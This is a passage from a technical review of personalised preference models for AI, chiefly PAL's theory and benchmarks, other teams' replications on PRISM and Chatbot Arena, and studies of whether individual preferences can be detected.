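Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about PAL-A with a linear *f*. If *A* is the matrix that *f* applies, learning *f* amounts to learning a Mahalanobis distance with *M* = *A*ᵀ*A*. The theorems assume that each of *N* users answers *m* comparisons, that *K* is smaller than both *N* and *D*, and that the two items in every comparison are drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere. The theorems bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the fitted model does on new comparisons than the best model of the same form.

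For users in the training data, with suitable limits on the size of the parameters, the excess risk is at most about

√((*D*² + *KD* + *KN*)/(*Nm*)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Once there are about *D*² users, this shrinks to √(*K*/*m*), so the number of comparisons each user must answer grows with *K*. The matching result for separate ideal points, from Canal and colleagues, is √(*D*/*m*). With 1,000 dimensions and five prototypes, the same guarantee takes about 200 times fewer comparisons per user. Wang and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't stand in the way, because a user now brings *K* − 1 unknowns instead of *D*.

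The second theorem covers new users from the same population, for whom PAL fits only the weights. Their excess risk is at most about

√((*D*² + *DK*²)/*N*) + √(*K*/*m*).

The first term depends on how many people were in the training data, not on how many comparisons each person answered, so a developer who wants the model to work well for new users should recruit more people before asking the same people more questions. The second term falls as the new user answers more comparisons.

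In 1,000 dimensions, *D*² users is a million people. The proofs also use random pairs, whereas two answers to the same prompt usually resemble each other far more than two random points on a sphere do. A small excess risk means only that the learned model predicts nearly as well as the best model of this form, which may itself be poor if people's ideal points are not mixtures of *K* prototypes.

### Tests with known groups

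In simulations, PAL predicted choices less accurately when *K* was smaller than the true number of groups. Chen and colleagues created 100 users whose ideal points fell on three positions in a plane, and fitted PAL-A to 100 comparisons from each. With one prototype, the model placed it near the centre of the three groups and predicted 72% of held-out choices correctly. Accuracy rose to 84% with two prototypes and 91% with three. They also simulated users from Anthropic's Persona data, which consists of statements that a person with a given interest, such as art or mathematics, would or would not agree with. Given enough data, accuracy for users in the training data approached 100% as *K* reached the true number of personas. New users needed more comparisons as *K* grew, in line with the second theorem.

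The main test of PAL on text used Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, which Xinyu Li, Zachary Lipton and Liu Leqi had adapted for P-DPO, their method for personalising a language model without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues kept the real posts, summaries and worker identities but gave the ten most active workers synthetic preferences, so that a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter one. To test PAL on unseen users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers and randomly assigned 70% of them to prefer longer summaries. PAL had two prototypes and learned each new user's weights from ten comparisons.

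| Model | Accuracy, seen users | Accuracy, unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model (DPO) | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A-Large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8% | 91.6% |

On seen users, PAL-B matched P-DPO with a model about a twentieth of the size (352 million parameters against 6.7 billion). PAL's 37-point lead on unseen users is less impressive than it looks, because PAL was given ten of each new user's choices, while P-DPO used none and gave every new user the same generic profile. There were also only two kinds of users, and one error-free answer is enough in principle to tell them apart.

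The test also provides little evidence about ideal points as such. No user in it prefers an intermediate length, so a vector model that used only length would fit both groups. The test also has no users who are real mixtures of the two prototypes.

PAL-A did much worse than PAL-B on new users, and more data didn't help, since its accuracy was still only 74% after 100 comparisons. Always predicting that users prefer the longer summary would score about 70% without any personalisation, if the 31 users count about equally. PAL-A is also more sensitive to the embeddings it starts from. The Tiny version's accuracy on seen users was 53%, close to chance, with embeddings from one language model and 73% with those from another. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and say that PAL-A may take extra engineering to work well. Both theorems are about PAL-A with a linear *f*, but the best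 results came from PAL-B. The Reddit data also had only ten training users, while the first theorem requires about *D*².

To test PAL on images, Chen and colleagues made the Pick-a-Filter dataset from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between two AI-generated pictures. They split the users into two groups and decided that one likes blue tints and the other red. In some pairs they gave the picture the user had chosen a tint that the user's group likes, and in others they gave the rejected picture a tint that the group dislikes. When every pair had a tint, PAL-B predicted 95.2% of choices correctly and a pooled model 75.4%. Any model that knows the user's group can predict the choice from the tint alone, so the result shows that PAL can discover two groups without being told who belongs to which, but not that real users of image generators form such groups.

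On the original Pick-a-Pic data, PAL-B with a single prototype predicted 70.0% of choices on test pairs that did not overlap with the training data, against 68.0% for PickScore, an established pooled model trained on the same choices. PAL-B trained only 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen image model of nearly a billion, while PickScore's developers trained every parameter of a model that size. With one prototype, though, every user has the same weight of 1, so this version of PAL is also a pooled model, and its result supports using small networks on good embeddings. Chen and colleagues chose one prototype because people had labelled the pictures according to a strict rubric, which left little disagreement to model. Users disagreed on 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one of them had judged, and on none of the test pairs.

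## How ideal point models fare on people's judgments

In most of their own tests of PAL, Chen and colleagues decided in advance what each user would prefer. Four other teams have since tested PAL, two of them on real people's choices, and got much weaker results.

### Other teams' tests of PAL

Both teams that used real choices drew on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models during 8,011 live conversations. Bose and colleagues compared PAL with their own method, LoRe. They kept the 1,286 participants with at least six conversations and treated half as seen users and half as unseen. They also used the Reddit summaries again, with the real choices of 40 workers instead of synthetic preferences about length. PAL learned from 100 comparisons by each seen worker and 50 by each unseen one.

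*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used parts of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Earlier researchers had filtered both datasets to keep the users whose choices looked most personal.

| Data | Tested by | PAL | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, seen users | Bose and colleagues | 70.8% | 64.0% |
| PRISM, unseen users | Bose and colleagues | 59.0% | 61.0% |
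| Reddit summaries, seen users | Bose and colleagues | 64.1% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries, unseen users | Bose and colleagues | 64.9% | 60.0% |
| PRISM, filtered | Zhang and colleagues | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered | Zhang and colleagues | 57.3% | 67.2% |

On the Reddit data, PAL beat the pooled model by four or five percentage points, but its accuracy was far below the 90% or more it had reached when the workers' preferences were synthetic. The lead also depended on data being scarce. With 150 comparisons per seen worker, the pooled model's accuracy rose to 63.2% for seen workers and 64.3% for unseen ones, compared with 64.4% and 63.8% for PAL.

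On PRISM, PAL helped only the people in its training data. Bose and colleagues had fewer than four comparisons per person on average, which is very little for placing a new user. The choice of variant may also have mattered. None of the four teams names the variant it ran, but the parameter count Bose and colleagues report for PAL fits PAL-A. In Chen and colleagues' own test, PAL-B did much better than PAL-A on unseen users, so it might have done better on PRISM.

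In Zhang and colleagues' test, PAL performed worse than the pooled model on both datasets, even when they used a language model with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. They trained the pooled model on the unfiltered data, which may have given it an advantage.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tested PAL on simulated users. GPT-4o played 84 people, each with two traits, such as liking concise and humorous answers. PAL scored 56% after 5 answers from a new user, 59% after 10 and 61% after 20. Variational Preference Learning (VPL), in which a neural network condenses a user's past choices into a list of numbers, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. The team's own method, PReF, which resembles LoRe, reached 85%. The paper calls the measure a win rate in one place and the area under a curve of correct against false detections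 in another, but 50% means no benefit on either.

This result reflects worse on PAL than the one on PRISM, because these users differed in a simple way. Their traits came from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose and concise. If each pair takes up one dimension, PAL's eight prototypes can enclose every user's ideal point, so the problem was probably in how PAL was fitted. The team ran eight tuning experiments for each method, and PAL may need more.

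Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had to alter PAL to test it because their benchmark has only one question per user. They replaced the user weights with a neural network that predicts those weights from the user's recent posts, and trained this version on Chatbot Arena data. The benchmark consists of 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet the user's stated requirements and the other to avoid them.

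Without the user's posts, the altered PAL had no information about the user and scored between 49% and 51% in the three subject areas, no better than guessing. With the posts, it scored between 52% and 57%. When Ma and colleagues switched to a smaller language model, PAL scored between 57% and 62% without the posts and did worse with them. A standard reward model scored higher than PAL in every case. The benchmark measures how well the replacement network predicts a user's taste from their posts, so it is weak evidence about PAL's ability to learn from choices.

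### Whether there are individual preferences to find

Chen and colleagues think Pick-a-Pic is more likely to contain few individual preferences for any model to learn than PAL is to be bad at learning them. People who judged the same training pair under the dataset's strict rubric all agreed 94.4% of the time. A pooled model that always predicted the majority choice would be right at least half the time on the remaining pairs, and so about 97% of the time overall. Actual pooled models score around 70% on this dataset, so nearly all their errors must come from something other than differences in taste.

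Nobody can calculate such a figure for PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts and so, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, never judged the same answers. If one person picks a short answer about tax and another picks a long answer about grief, we can't tell whether that's because they have different preferences or because they asked different questions.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) looked directly for individual preferences. They model each user's reward as the sum of a shared reward and a personal deviation, both linear in the answer's embedding. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a pooled model, so the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the deviations contribute.

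They applied it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 users who had made at least 50 comparisons in English, with a median of 225. The full model predicted held-out choices about three percentage points better than the reward model they started from, but removing the personal deviations changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Users with more than 200 comparisons showed no benefit from the deviations either. For 60 new users, fitting a deviation to 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by about one point, and even fitting it to 50 did not improve accuracy. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else.

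A method may find nothing because it is too weak, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in PRISM to see whether they could recover them. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and made half the users favour one end and half the other. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, so the method can find a division between users in this amount of data. However, the planted preference was strong, at half the size of the typical difference between two answers' embeddings, and real preferences could be much weaker.

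Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their result concerns what this method can recover from these embeddings and this amount of data, and it doesn't rule out preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings encode differently. They used a single language model for the embeddings. Even with synthetic users designed to have different preferences, the method matched only about half to their own preferences.

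This result bears on ideal point models because, with a linear map, the personal part of an ideal point score is the same kind of linear term that Eldagla and colleagues fitted. The shared quadratic term could make individual differences easier to detect, and PAL's neural network could capture differences that no linear term can. But if users of these datasets had strongly different ideal points, some trace of them should have appeared in the linear fits.

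In Community Alignment, for example, the longer answer won only 50.8% of the time. This near-even split could mean that people were indifferent to length, or that their tastes were opposed, like those of the two readers who wanted 150 and 900 words. If tastes were opposed, and if the embeddings record length, the personal deviations should have improved the predictions. They did not, so indifference is the more likely explanation.

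LoRe had seemed to show the opposite, with a published accuracy of 71.0% on PRISM for both seen and unseen users. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code presented chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. Their private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected LoRe's published accuracies. They did not rerun PAL, so we don't know whether the bug also affected PAL's scores in that comparison.

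Two other findings suggest that individual preferences do exist. Zhang and colleagues' method, P-GenRM, uses a language model to describe a user from three past choices and then score new answers against that description. It reached 65.3% on the filtered PRISM data, two points above the pooled model, but only 57.7% when it used the histories of eight similar users instead of the user's own. The user's own history must contain something useful that the others lack, although this could partly be the subject of the conversation. The filtering also matters, because Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM without selecting for personal preferences.

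Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and learned each one's preferences from 15 comparisons. In the next 15, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly scientists and engineers, and may have shared many tastes. They weren't shown answers tailored to other volunteers, so the study didn't test whether tailoring answers to each individual mattered.

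### Ideal points from people's own words

The most favourable evidence for the model comes from political discussion. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) used 11 datasets in which 1,462 participants wrote their views on subjects including abortion, campus protests, Brexit and the minimum wage, then rated or voted on statements by other people or by AI. They used the embedding of a participant's own text as the ideal point, rather than estimating it from choices, and predicted that the participant would prefer statements closer to it.

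This works moderately well with ordinary embeddings. Sentence-T5-XL, the best of the models Blair and colleagues tried, put the preferred statement closer 65.2% of the time. But people who agree often use the same words, so the model could be responding to the wording. To separate opinion from wording, they had GPT-4o rewrite participants' texts in two ways, once with the same opinion in new words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. For example, one participant had written that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion but barely changes the embedding.

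On 875 of these tests, Sentence-T5-XL placed the text with the same opinion closer only 48.3% of the time, and BGE-large, another widely used model, did so 6.3% of the time. Developers train embedding models largely to find texts on the same subject, and a statement and its opposite share a subject.

The remedy is to learn which parts of the embedding matter for agreement. Blair and colleagues fitted a matrix *L* for each topic and scored a statement *x* for a participant with text *a* as

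−‖*L*ᵀ*x* − *L*ᵀ*a*‖².

The matrix reduces each embedding to 20 numbers, and training adjusts it so that distances between the reduced embeddings predict the votes. This is a Mahalanobis distance with *M* = *LL*ᵀ, restricted to 20 dimensions. Using more dimensions did not improve the results. Because the participant's text supplies the ideal point, a new person adds no unknowns, so the obstacle that Wang and colleagues proved no longer applies.

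Blair and colleagues fitted *L* to some participants' votes and tested it on other participants. Its accuracy averaged 77.6% across the 11 datasets and 81.1% on the rewritten texts, which they had not used in training. They then relaxed the model's assumptions one at a time.

| Scoring rule | Real votes | Rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after one shared linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
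| Separate maps for participants and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product instead of distance | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The nonlinear map did worse on both tests, probably because it overfitted the training votes. PAL-A also uses a nonlinear map on top of frozen embeddings, so overfitting may have hurt its results on small datasets too. Using separate maps made little difference on real votes but lowered the score by seven points on the rewritten texts.

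The last row tests the distance rule itself. On real votes, distance did no better than the inner product, which is a vector model. Distance won only on the rewritten texts. Blair and colleagues suggest that the quadratic term, which the inner product lacks, may capture a statement's quality. The design of the rewritten-text test could also explain the difference, because the right answer is always a paraphrase of the participant's own text and so lies close to the ideal point by construction. No participant voted on these paraphrases. The real votes support a shared linear map into a few dimensions, but they don't favour an ideal point over a direction.

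Four of the 11 datasets in the average also have only 11 to 19 participants, so only a few people in each were available for testing. All four scoring rules use the participant's text. Some statements are popular with nearly everyone, and testing a rule that ignored the participant would show how much of the 77.6% comes from that popularity.

A person's text can also reveal too little about their views. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 913 errors by another version of their model, an embedding model retrained on synthetic rewritten texts. GPT-4o attributed a fifth of the errors to texts with too little information about the participant's views. In a Bowling Green discussion with short comments, that share was 73%.

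### Why political statements may suit the model better

Statements about abortion mainly express a position, which attracts some voters and puts off others, and a few dimensions can describe most of this disagreement. Readers of chatbot answers agree more about what they want. In Community Alignment, the shared reward that Eldagla and colleagues found favoured confidence, helpfulness and fluency, among other qualities. Because most readers want more of these, they belong in the shared part of the score, which leaves less for an ideal point to explain.

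Participants in a deliberation vote on a common set of statements about one question, so differences between their votes reflect differences between the people. They also state their own position before voting. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot how photosynthesis works reveals almost nothing about how long or how technical an answer they want, so a model has to infer this from their later choices.

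Controversial topics alone do not make personal terms useful. PRISM's organisers particularly emphasised values and controversial topics, yet Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal terms there. Participants judged a model's answers to their own questions, and two answers to a question about abortion may both be cautious surveys of the arguments. If the answers take nearly the same position, even people with opposite views have little reason to choose differently.
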